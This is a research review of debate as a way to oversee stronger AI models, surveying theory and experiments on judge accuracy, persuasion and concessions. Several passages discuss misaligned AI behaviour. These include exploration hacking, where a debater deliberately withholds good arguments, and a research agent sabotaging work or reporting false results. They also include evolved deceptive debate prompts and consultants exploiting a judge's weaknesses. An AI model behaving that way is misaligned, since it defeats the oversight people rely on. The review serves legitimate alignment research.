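An argument that still holds when a few of its steps are wrong may not need a second debater. For precisely defined mathematical problems, a judge can verify very difficult answers by questioning one untrusted AI, but the standard proof of this fails when some steps depend on human judgement. Chen and colleagues recover part of the result by letting the judge spot-check the human judgements, as long as a small share of wrong judgements wouldn't change the answer. Their method requires a full specification of the calculation in advance, whereas Alice can choose her subclaims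 as the debate proceeds.

### Can models learn to play this way?

Training can fail to find a good strategy even when one exists. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on questions from QuALITY. They began with two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, and later tried versions with three and eight billion. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, and Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match these models' verdicts on the subclaims. Every fifth iteration, they used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

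Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did little better. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

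Guan and Hou describe the outcome as a mixture of uninformative play and exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements support only the uninformative play. The smallest prover barely changed from the model they started with, so there is little sign that it learned to exploit anything.

Guan and Hou also argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not just scale. The experiment can't clearly separate these explanations, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, the judge's verdicts were noisy, and the largest model trained for only 120 iterations, which took four days. It also didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden errors. The results seem like weak evidence against the theory, and better evidence that small models can't play the game well enough to test it.

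Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study the learning problem mathematically. Their debaters don't know in advance what will convince the judge, and they see only the verdicts, never the correct answers. In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly and the proposer can choose between two arguments. One always leads the judge to the true answer, while the other lets the opponent's reply decide the verdict. A proposer choosing at random has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the argument that leaves the verdict to its opponent. If the opponent then replies in a way that helps the proposer, the proposer wins and has no reason ever to change its answer. If the opponent always argued for the other answer, the proposer would soon correct its mistake.

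A judge's errors can lead the debaters to make many more errors. Suppose that with a perfect judge, the debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes before learning to answer correctly. Lechner and colleagues show that for some problems, $k$ wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ wrong labels cause about $k$ mistakes plus some smaller terms, so the learner's error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels. With debate it may never fall that far, so a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave a model wrong on much more than 1% of questions.

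They proved this for debaters that cooperate in learning what the judge accepts, and for problems chosen to make learning difficult, so the proof doesn't predict how much noise would harm a language model. Competition isn't necessarily safer, since in another of their examples opposing debaters can be wrong half the time even with a perfect judge, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Reinforcement learning on ordinary debates, which a later section covers, gives more direct evidence about language models.

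### What a safety case needs besides honest play

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what else would have to be true for debate training to make a system safe. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. They need to show that training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy; that the agent rarely makes mistakes at that equilibrium; that it stays this accurate in use; and that its remaining mistakes can't cause a disaster.

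Training might fail to reach the equilibrium if a model deliberately avoids trying good arguments, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Roger saw the same weakness in open consultancy. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting exploration hacking, such as training the estimator further against a fixed prover to see whether the prover's reward drops, but they don't yet know how to rule it out.

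Accuracy at the equilibrium depends on more than the rules of the game. The people who judge the final subclaims must not make systematic errors, and any model that stands in for them must imitate them faithfully. The arguments must be stable, and it must be possible to reach the truth by step-by-step argument. That may not always be possible: an experienced researcher may sense that a project is promising without being able to argue for it step by step. Conversely, a debater might defend a false claim by using a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of those subclaims wouldn't notice.

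Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. The later result by Lechner and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, at least when the debaters still have to learn what the judge accepts.

To keep the agent accurate in use, the developers would continue training it on debates about its actual work. They would also confine it to an offline data centre, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, take out a research paper and reset everything. They would then hold several debates about whether the paper was sound, and use it only if it passed them all. Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that each mistake is as harmful as possible. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 0.5% of its actions. It would make five mistakes on average in 1,000 actions, so the safety case would fail if five well-chosen mistakes could sabotage the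 research. The argument doesn't cover systems that could do serious harm with a single action, because retraining would come too late.

Buhl and colleagues don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the broader objection that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

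## When only the debaters have read the source, does the correct side win?

Most experiments on debate use looser rules than those proofs do. The debaters argue in ordinary prose, and the judge reads the whole exchange. Many of the experiments take their questions from QuALITY, whose passages are mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. On its hard questions, most people who had 45 seconds to search the story chose a wrong answer, while people with unlimited time found the correct one. The experimenters keep the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, assign one to each debater, and either hide the story from the judge or let the judge look at it briefly.

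Because each side is assigned equally often, the correct-side advantage can be calculated from judge accuracy. For example, a judge who is right 80% of the time gives the correct side an advantage of 60 percentage points.

### Short arguments from hired writers

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three quotations. The writers had to work out for themselves which answers were correct. They earned a 10-cent bonus each time a judge accepted a correct answer they had defended, and a 50-cent bonus when the judge accepted a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

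The 194 judges had 90 seconds for each question. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and arguments. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The quotations seem to have helped a little, and the arguments added nothing. Judges were about four points more likely to accept an answer for each extra quotation that came with it. In a survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

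One possible reason is that the writers never answered each other. The same team tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten writers added rebuttals to the existing arguments. The 16 judges, selected for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each decision. The judges chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

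The correct side had somewhat better arguments. When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample out of ten, rebuttals for the correct answer averaged 7.9 and those for the wrong answer 7.1. On questions of fact, writers defending the wrong answer were at a strong disadvantage and sometimes took things out of context or lied. On questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, the two sides were more evenly matched. A debater choosing its own side would therefore have a clear reason to pick the correct answer on some questions but hardly any on others.

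### Expert debaters and judges who see only quotations

Michael and colleagues, whose experiment included the Pashkov debate, changed several things at once. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters and could ask for more rounds. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates took an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

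Michael and colleagues suspect that these changes explain why debate helped their judges but not those of Parrish and colleagues. If a debate can always go on for another round, a debater has to expect the opponent to expose a false claim. But the judges' access to the story also changed. Judges in the two-turn experiment could look at the story themselves and were right about 75% of the time without reading any arguments. Michael and colleagues' judges couldn't, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. It's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the longer format and how much from not letting judges look at the story.

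The ten-point lead over consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy several months after the debates started, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 human debates that the judges got wrong. In 46%, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from that debater, and in 29% the opponent exploited a mistaken intuition the judge had. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could respond to the other. Some debates had more than one of these problems. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts.

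Michael and colleagues infer from this that more skilled experts would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. A better debater wouldn't miss the decisive evidence, while a better consultant would hide it more effectively. But the debater defending the wrong answer would also improve. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correct verdicts may have depended on that debater's mistakes, which are hard to spot because a reader has to imagine a more convincing lie than the one the debater told.

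When GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, replaced the human experts, debate no longer did better than consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often wasted space repeating quotations, and it argued poorly for wrong answers. As a consultant, it persuaded judges 74% of the time when its answer was correct but only 13% of the time when it was wrong, whereas human consultants with wrong answers persuaded judges 40% of the time.

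By the earlier calculation, a GPT-4 consultant that knew the answer and could choose its side would have had a very strong incentive to tell the truth, largely because it was unable to defend falsehoods. Michael and colleagues think this inability may come partly from training for honesty and helpfulness. The incentive could shrink as models become better at deception.

### Training the debater and the judge

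Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to make Claude 2 a better debater. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because models didn't engage with their opponents, so in this one, two copies of the model each wrote a single argument, one for answer A and one for answer B, without seeing the other's. The reward for each argument was the judge's log-odds in favour of its answer. If the judge gave A 80% and B 20%, the argument for A received a reward of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, and the argument for B received about −1.4.

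Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, another version of Claude 2, to predict the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time, so the arguments added about 11 points after training. The 67% score is well above chance, which suggests that the wording of some questions reveals the answer.

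These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement shows that the judge got better at judging debates. The debaters became more persuasive with training, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between their strength and the judge's accuracy. When one debater was much stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on which of them had the correct answer, so skill could make up for at least part of the disadvantage of defending a wrong answer.

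### Do more persuasive debaters help the truth?

Khan and colleagues found the relationship that Radhakrishnan had looked for. In their debates, both debaters wrote at the same time for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument. Consultants had 300 words, so that judges read the same amount in both formats. A program marked whether each quotation actually appeared in the story. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants, and 21 people judged 47 questions.

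| What the judge receives | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

On these questions, giving the consultant an opponent made the correct side's advantage much larger. It rose from 56 points in consultancy to 76 in debate for human judges, and from 8 to 52 for model judges. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so model judges that saw only the debate were still considerably less accurate.

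Letting human judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy. This counts against one of Michael and colleagues' explanations for their own better results.

Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of varying strength from four models to see what happens as debaters improve. Their most effective method was best-of-N, in which a model writes several arguments for its assigned answer at each turn and uses the one that a second model rates most likely to convince the judge. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains levelled off beyond 16 arguments. Like the judge, the second model couldn't see the story. It also wasn't told which answer was correct, so it selected arguments only for persuasiveness.

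The debaters then played a tournament for Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share of their debates equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

when they take turns defending each answer. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, and Claude 2.1 without any selection had a rating of zero, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 69% of debates between them. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the gap widened as the debater's overall rating rose. On a separate set of questions, where copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

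Best-of-N had the opposite effect on consultants, because it improved their arguments for wrong answers more than those for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest start out good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, which leaves more room for improvement on the wrong side. It isn't obvious why the same doesn't happen in debate, but one plausible reason is that searching through many arguments helps a debater more when the story contains a passage that settles the question in its favour. Stronger debaters did use longer quotations and more genuine ones.

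The decline in consultancy also reflects how the judge behaved. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* notes that Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which keeps accuracy below 60% when half of the consultants are wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as a baseline that can induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. Human judges were right 78% of the time in consultancy, so their results are probably a fairer test of debate.

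### How much depends on the quotations?

Khan and colleagues repeated the model-judged debates without quotations, and accuracy fell. Accuracy was higher when debates consisted only of quotations than when debaters could add their own arguments, so those arguments helped the wrong side, at least with these judges. Of the human judges surveyed, 81% said they mostly relied on the quotations.

A judge who can't read the story can catch a debater's inventions only by relying on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could make up a plot in which its answer is correct. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge can verify evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats an earlier criticism that verifying quotations while letting only the debaters read the story limits how well QuALITY can test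 the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

Even when debaters could quote the story, people judged 12% of the debates wrongly. In two-thirds of those, the debater with the correct answer chose its evidence badly, often missing a quotation that would have settled the matter or repeating an earlier one. In about a quarter, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In such cases, a debater may know the answer but be unable to prove it to the judge, and would have less to gain from defending it.

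There are two other reasons to be careful with the growing correct-side advantage. First, GPT-4-Turbo and the other models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this by using the most plausible wrong answers and rewriting the prompts, but some of the advantage may still reflect reluctance or lack of practice. Second, the ratings came from model judges, which are evidently not persuaded by quite the same things as people. When people judged two weaker debaters, they were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, as expected, but they were about equally accurate with both, although model judges had rated one far above the other.

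A later experiment suggests that selecting for persuasiveness can eventually favour deceptive methods. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) kept the debaters' models fixed and improved only the prompts that told them how to argue. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rational argument, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, they tested the prompts against each other in debates on QuALITY, discarded half, and had a model write variations on the rest.

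Prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. But this figure comes from a run with only ten questions and includes a family of deliberately bad prompts, which probably inflates the correlation. In a run with 100 questions, the rational prompts led for most of it, but deceptive ones, which had started from instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone.

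### Training debaters against themselves

Training can change the arguments a model produces, while best-of-N only selects among those it can already produce. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, first to imitate debates from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, and then through debates against itself. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts to make it harder to mislead and its stated confidence more reliable.

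Whenever it was the model's turn, it wrote two different speeches for its assigned answer. The researchers played out the rest of the debate after each speech and recorded the judge's average final confidence in that answer, $r_1$ or $r_2$. They then trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where $\gamma$ was 7 for debate. If the judge's confidence averaged 0.7 after the first speech and 0.5 after the second, the target was about 80%. The size of the difference therefore mattered, as well as which speech did better.

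This training raised the model's win rate from 31% to 67% in debates against versions of itself from different stages of training. Judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points, although the training never rewarded accuracy. A consultant trained in the same way persuaded the judge to accept its answers 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge was no more accurate than before.

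The two models had learned to persuade differently. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant quoted fewer, though this result was barely statistically significant. When it quoted in its second speech, it nearly always repeated a quotation from its first. When Arnesen and colleagues tried a new judge, GPT-4o, the debaters that had done well with the old judge did well again. This was much less true of the consultants, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the old judge's particular weaknesses.

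### Do debaters actually refute each other?

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because lies are hard to maintain against an opponent who can expose them. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by showing the judge both sides of a question without letting the sides respond to each other. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Accuracy was 72% when the judge read a consultant's case for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two verdicts, and 75% when the judge read both cases together. A full debate, in which the sides could respond to each other, raised accuracy only to 77%.

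Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from comparing two independent cases. Single-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges did worse as the debate went on. Either the models were bad at refutation or the judges didn't make use of it. Either way, these results suggest the correct side had better evidence in the story. They give little support to the stronger claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

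Having an opponent may still matter during training. The consultants in the comparison had learned to persuade a judge who heard only them, and a judge may be more likely to notice an unsupported claim when a well-supported one appears beside it. Refutation may also be more useful in debates between people. The deciding evidence about Pashkov came out only after several exchanges, and a quarter of the judges' mistakes in that experiment came from ending the debate before any exchange.

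### Why assigned sides can't reveal a choice

In all of these experiments, the models were told which answer to defend. Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs on both sides of 1,252 questions, and every comparison was between two speeches for the same answer. The model therefore learned which speech was more convincing, even when the answer was wrong, but it never learned whether it would have done better defending the other answer.

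Radhakrishnan's method did reward the winning side and penalise the losing one, which might look like a lesson in picking the right side. But each copy of the model received its side together with the question. A penalty made the losing argument less likely the next time the model had the same assignment, so the model could respond only by arguing differently. Training of this kind changes

$$P(\text{argument} \mid \text{question, assigned side})$$

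while a model's choice of side depends on

$$P(\text{side} \mid \text{question})$$

which the reward never acts on directly. Since half of the assignments are wrong answers, a model that does well in training has learned to make a good case for either side.

If the judge is right 77% of the time, an informed debater that always chose the correct side would win 77% of its debates against an equal opponent, compared with 23% if it always chose the wrong side. That's a strong incentive to be truthful on average, though not on questions where the wrong answer usually wins. The experiments can't show whether a model would recognise those questions, or whether it would choose the side most likely to win.

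In his talk on progress in debate research, Michael similarly said that the experiments had shown that a supervisor could reach more accurate verdicts, but that the aim is to train models whose own answers are more accurate. Kenton and colleagues later rewarded a model for convincing a judge that its own solutions to mathematics problems were correct, in a 2026 experiment described below.

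## Does the correct side keep its advantage when the judge has the same information?

In the QuALITY debates, a verified quotation could give the judge information that reasoning alone couldn't. If one sentence in the story settled the question, the judge didn't have to follow a difficult argument. Wrong answers rarely have equally good quotations to support them, so the correct side may owe much of its advantage to the quotations. A supervisor can't count on similar evidence when an AI's claim rests on a long chain of reasoning instead of a text.

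Debate also has to meet a higher standard when nothing is hidden. A judge who can't read the story may do little better than guess alone, whereas a judge who can see a whole mathematics problem may simply solve it. Suppose the judge is right with probability $a$ when answering alone and $d$ after a debate. If each side is assigned equally often, the correct-side advantage is

$$2d-1=(2a-1)+2(d-a)$$

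The correct side would have an advantage of $2a-1$ even if the judge ignored the debaters. If a judge is right 80% of the time alone and 82% after a debate, the correct side has an advantage of 64 percentage points, but 60 of them come from what the judge already knew.

Khan and colleagues encountered this problem before they settled on QuALITY. They had GPT-4 argue for both answers to questions from ten standard datasets, with another copy of GPT-4 as the judge. On nine of the ten, the judge was less accurate than GPT-4 answering alone with the best of several prompting methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions. When a weaker judge, Claude 2, read GPT-4's debates on exam questions, it was no more accurate than when it answered alone.

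They suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. A judge that knows a lot about the subject can also rely on that knowledge and disregard the debate. On GPQA, a harder set of expert-written science questions on which GPT-4 then scored below 40%, the debaters knew too little to make a persuasive case. The team spent only a few weeks on these tests, so the results are weak evidence about what debate can do. But they suggest that a useful test needs debaters who know the answer and a judge who doesn't, but who could recognise a good argument for it.

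### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters had. In five "closed" tasks, everyone saw only the question. These tasks used exam questions in many subjects, GPQA, TruthfulQA, school mathematics and artificial logic puzzles. The ninth task used college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

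Every question had two answers. In the mathematics task, both were short computer programs, only one of which produced the right result. In the logic task, the wrong answer was the correct chain of reasoning with its statements negated. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers generally picked the wrong answer at random instead of the most tempting one, which probably made some questions easier for a judge to answer alone.

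Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. Each debate had three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. At each turn, the model wrote four arguments and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table compares their accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when answering alone, without the article if there was one.

| Judge | Article hidden | Closed tasks |
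|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for closed tasks. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so it had no disadvantage to overcome. Of the two informative judges, one showed a small gain from debate and the other showed no significant difference. The gain had a p-value of 0.037, which could easily be chance when four judges are compared. On the questions with images, debate and answering alone also did not differ significantly.

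Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, including the closed ones, where nobody had shown this before. But a consultant who is assigned a side sometimes has to argue for the wrong answer, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* calls "forced false advocacy". This lowers the judge's accuracy in consultancy but doesn't affect a judge answering alone. On closed tasks, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with no help, worse after a debate and worse still after talking to a consultant. For those two judges, having an opponent reduced the harm done by one-sided persuasion but didn't make the debate useful on balance.

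Most changes to the format made little difference. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect, so further rebuttal seems to have added little. Choosing the best of four arguments didn't noticeably improve judge accuracy either. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either made no difference or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that does this may rely on its own reasoning and disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

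GPQA appeared in two versions, one closed and one with a text hidden from the judge, which was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Both debaters could read it, so the one defending the wrong answer had to find support in a document that explained why that answer was wrong. These debaters were much closer to knowing the correct answer than the QuALITY debaters were. So in at least one of the three tasks with a hidden text, what the judge could see and how much the debaters knew both changed.

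### When the judge misses a correct objection

If debaters know more than the judge but don't help the judge, they may be arguing badly, or the judge may not be using their arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge didn't act on it.

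The 12 TruthfulQA debates went wrong for more varied reasons. Six questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing an interpretation that suited it. In two debates, the correct side argued poorly. In another two, the judge was inattentive and let the wrong side draw its focus to only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error. The last depended on facts that the judge couldn't check without an outside source, which shows that a judge and debaters given the same question may still have different knowledge.

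More recent models can do better. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal asked a judge whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. A critic chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and the judge saw the same problem and solution as the critic. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. In the other two, it made no significant difference.

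In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's objections. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge was gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Elasky and colleagues found signs of real checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but only 31% after debate.

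One of its failures resembles those in the logic debates. A program gave the right result for every input except zero, and the critic, which knew the answer, pointed this out. The judge then wrote a table of checks in which the program treated zero as a special case, although the code did not, and confidently rejected the objection.

Failures like these might be less common under the stricter rules of the 2018 proposal, where the judge only has to settle one small point. Tracing a program with an input of zero, or checking one inference in a logic puzzle, is much easier than deciding which of two long arguments is sound. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of the looser format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

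### Do stronger debaters help the correct side more?

On QuALITY, the correct side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend across their tasks with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without the selection from four arguments. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them.

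Like Khan and colleagues, they gave each debater separate Elo ratings for defending correct and wrong answers, but used 500 instead of 400 in the rating formula. All five debaters had a higher rating when defending correct answers, and the difference was especially clear on closed tasks. So the correct side keeps its advantage when nothing is hidden. But on closed tasks the advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's overall rating, and judge accuracy varied little between debaters. When the article was hidden, the advantage grew slightly with overall rating and stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

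The judge's own knowledge could produce this pattern on closed tasks. If a judge ignores the arguments and is right 85% of the time, every debater wins 85% of the debates in which it defends the correct answer, whoever the opponent is, and the formula gives each debater an advantage of about 377 points. This advantage looks large but doesn't depend on the debaters' skill. Real judges don't ignore the debaters completely, but Kenton and colleagues think judges rely on them less when both have the same information. They got somewhat similar results with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge.

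If so, defending the correct answer is an advantage on closed tasks mainly because the judge tends to know that answer already. This gives little reason to expect debate to work on questions the judge can't answer.

A smaller replication in 2024 gave similar results for school mathematics. The researchers took 100 problems and had a model write a wrong answer with a false proof for each. Seven models each debated every other model in a single turn, before four judges ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate.

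In that experiment, persuasiveness seemed to have little to do with mathematical ability. GPT-4o was among the most capable of the seven models, yet it came last with both Llama judges, sixth with GPT-3.5 Turbo and fifth when it judged itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, came first with two judges and second with another. Judges may partly prefer arguments written by models like themselves, since GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked its own arguments first and Llama 2 7B favoured the larger Llama 2 13B. But that can't explain why GPT-4o rated its own arguments so low. A model that is good at mathematics may also quickly notice that its assigned proof is false, and argue for it weakly or not at all. The replication didn't test this.

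### Is the truth stronger, or is the other side giving up?

When a model trained to be honest concedes, as some did in the QuALITY debates, the correct side wins without making a better case. Khan and colleagues call conceding self-defeating behaviour, and they chose QuALITY partly because it is rarer there. A long story usually contains something that seems to support a tempting wrong answer, but a mathematics problem may not. On such problems, their debaters often gave up or pointed out errors they had introduced to reach the assigned answer. Changing the prompts didn't stop this.

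Concessions can make debate look excellent. Suppose the debater with the wrong answer concedes in a share $k$ of debates, the judge always notices, and otherwise the judge is right with probability $a$. Then

$$\text{judge accuracy}=k+(1-k)a$$

If the judge can only guess when both sides argue properly, so that $a$ is 50%, accuracy rises to 65% when the wrong side concedes in 30% of debates. This gives the correct side an advantage of 30 percentage points, even though the arguments did not help the judge. Khan and colleagues recommend optimizing debaters for their win rate across both sides instead of judge accuracy, because optimizing for accuracy rewards a model for giving up when it is wrong. They also recommend giving both debaters identical prompts, since telling a model that its answer is wrong makes it more likely to concede.

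To concede for this reason, a debater has to recognise that its answer is wrong. More capable models can do this more often, so their concessions could make the correct-side advantage grow with ability even if the truth is no easier to defend. A model rewarded only for winning would learn to stop conceding, which would remove this part of the advantage, but any part that came from stronger arguments would be more likely to survive.

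Concessions were probably uncommon in the closed debates that Kenton and colleagues ran. Even a weak judge should understand a concession, so frequent concessions should have produced larger gains than the researchers found. They also describe the arguments as cogent and well structured. But a debater can hold back without conceding, for example by leaving out its best misleading argument, and this would be much harder to see in a transcript.

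Counting concessions doesn't show how often debaters were unwilling to defend a false answer, because some may have conceded after trying and failing. Khan and colleagues note that it can be very hard to write a convincing proof of a false mathematical statement. When a debater tries to write one, fails and then concedes, the concession is evidence that the falsehood is hard to defend, as the theory of debate predicts. A concession reflects the debater's training if it could have written a convincing false proof but chose not to.

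One way to separate them would be to compare what the debater believes with what is true. Researchers could ask a model each question directly, several times, before assigning it an answer. The simplest versions of the two explanations then make different predictions about how often it wins:

| Assigned answer | If the truth is easier to defend | If the model is reluctant to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the model believes it | Often | Often |
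| Correct, but the model thinks it is wrong | Often | Rarely |
| Wrong, but the model thinks it is correct | Rarely | Often |
| Wrong, and the model knows it | Rarely | Rarely |

The informative cases are in the two middle rows, but ordinary experiments contain few of them because capable models are usually right. Kenton and colleagues sorted their debates by the model's own answer and found that judges were less accurate when that answer was wrong. This result is consistent with reluctance, but questions that a strong model gets wrong are probably also harder to judge. A fairer test would take two debaters of similar skill that disagree about a question and have each defend the same answer against the same opponent.

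Even then, a debater that believes the correct answer may know a better argument for it. To test this, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model, an ordinary version and a "helpful-only" version trained to follow instructions without the usual training in honesty. Both should answer equally well when asked directly, and the judge and questions should stay the same. If the correct side's advantage shrank sharply in the helpful-only version, much of it must have come from the ordinary version's reluctance to defend a wrong answer. If the advantage hardly changed, the truth would be easier to defend, at least for those questions and that judge. Khan and colleagues expected helpful-only models to debate better on these tasks, and Kenton and colleagues proposed repeating their study with such models, but neither team ran the comparison.

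## Can a debate correct a judge who starts out wrong?

On tasks where nothing was hidden, the judge's own knowledge gave the correct side much of its advantage. A judge's mistakes can also favor the wrong side. If a judge would answer only 40% of questions correctly without a debate, the wrong side starts with a lead of 20 percentage points, and the debate has to raise the judge's accuracy above 50% before debaters win more often by defending the correct answer.

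*Confirmation bias* describes the ideal judge as someone with neutral priors who doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours. Few people are neutral about everything they might have to judge, so it matters how often a debate changes their minds, and in which direction. Suppose the judge starts out right with probability $a$. The debate misleads a share $m$ of the judges who were right and corrects a share $c$ of those who were wrong. Then

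$$\text{judge accuracy} = a(1-m) + (1-a)c$$

If a debater doesn't know what the judge thinks, this total is its chance of winning with the true answer against an equal opponent. If it knows the judge is wrong, that chance is only $c$, so it is more likely to win by defending the judge's wrong answer whenever $c$ is below one half.

### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

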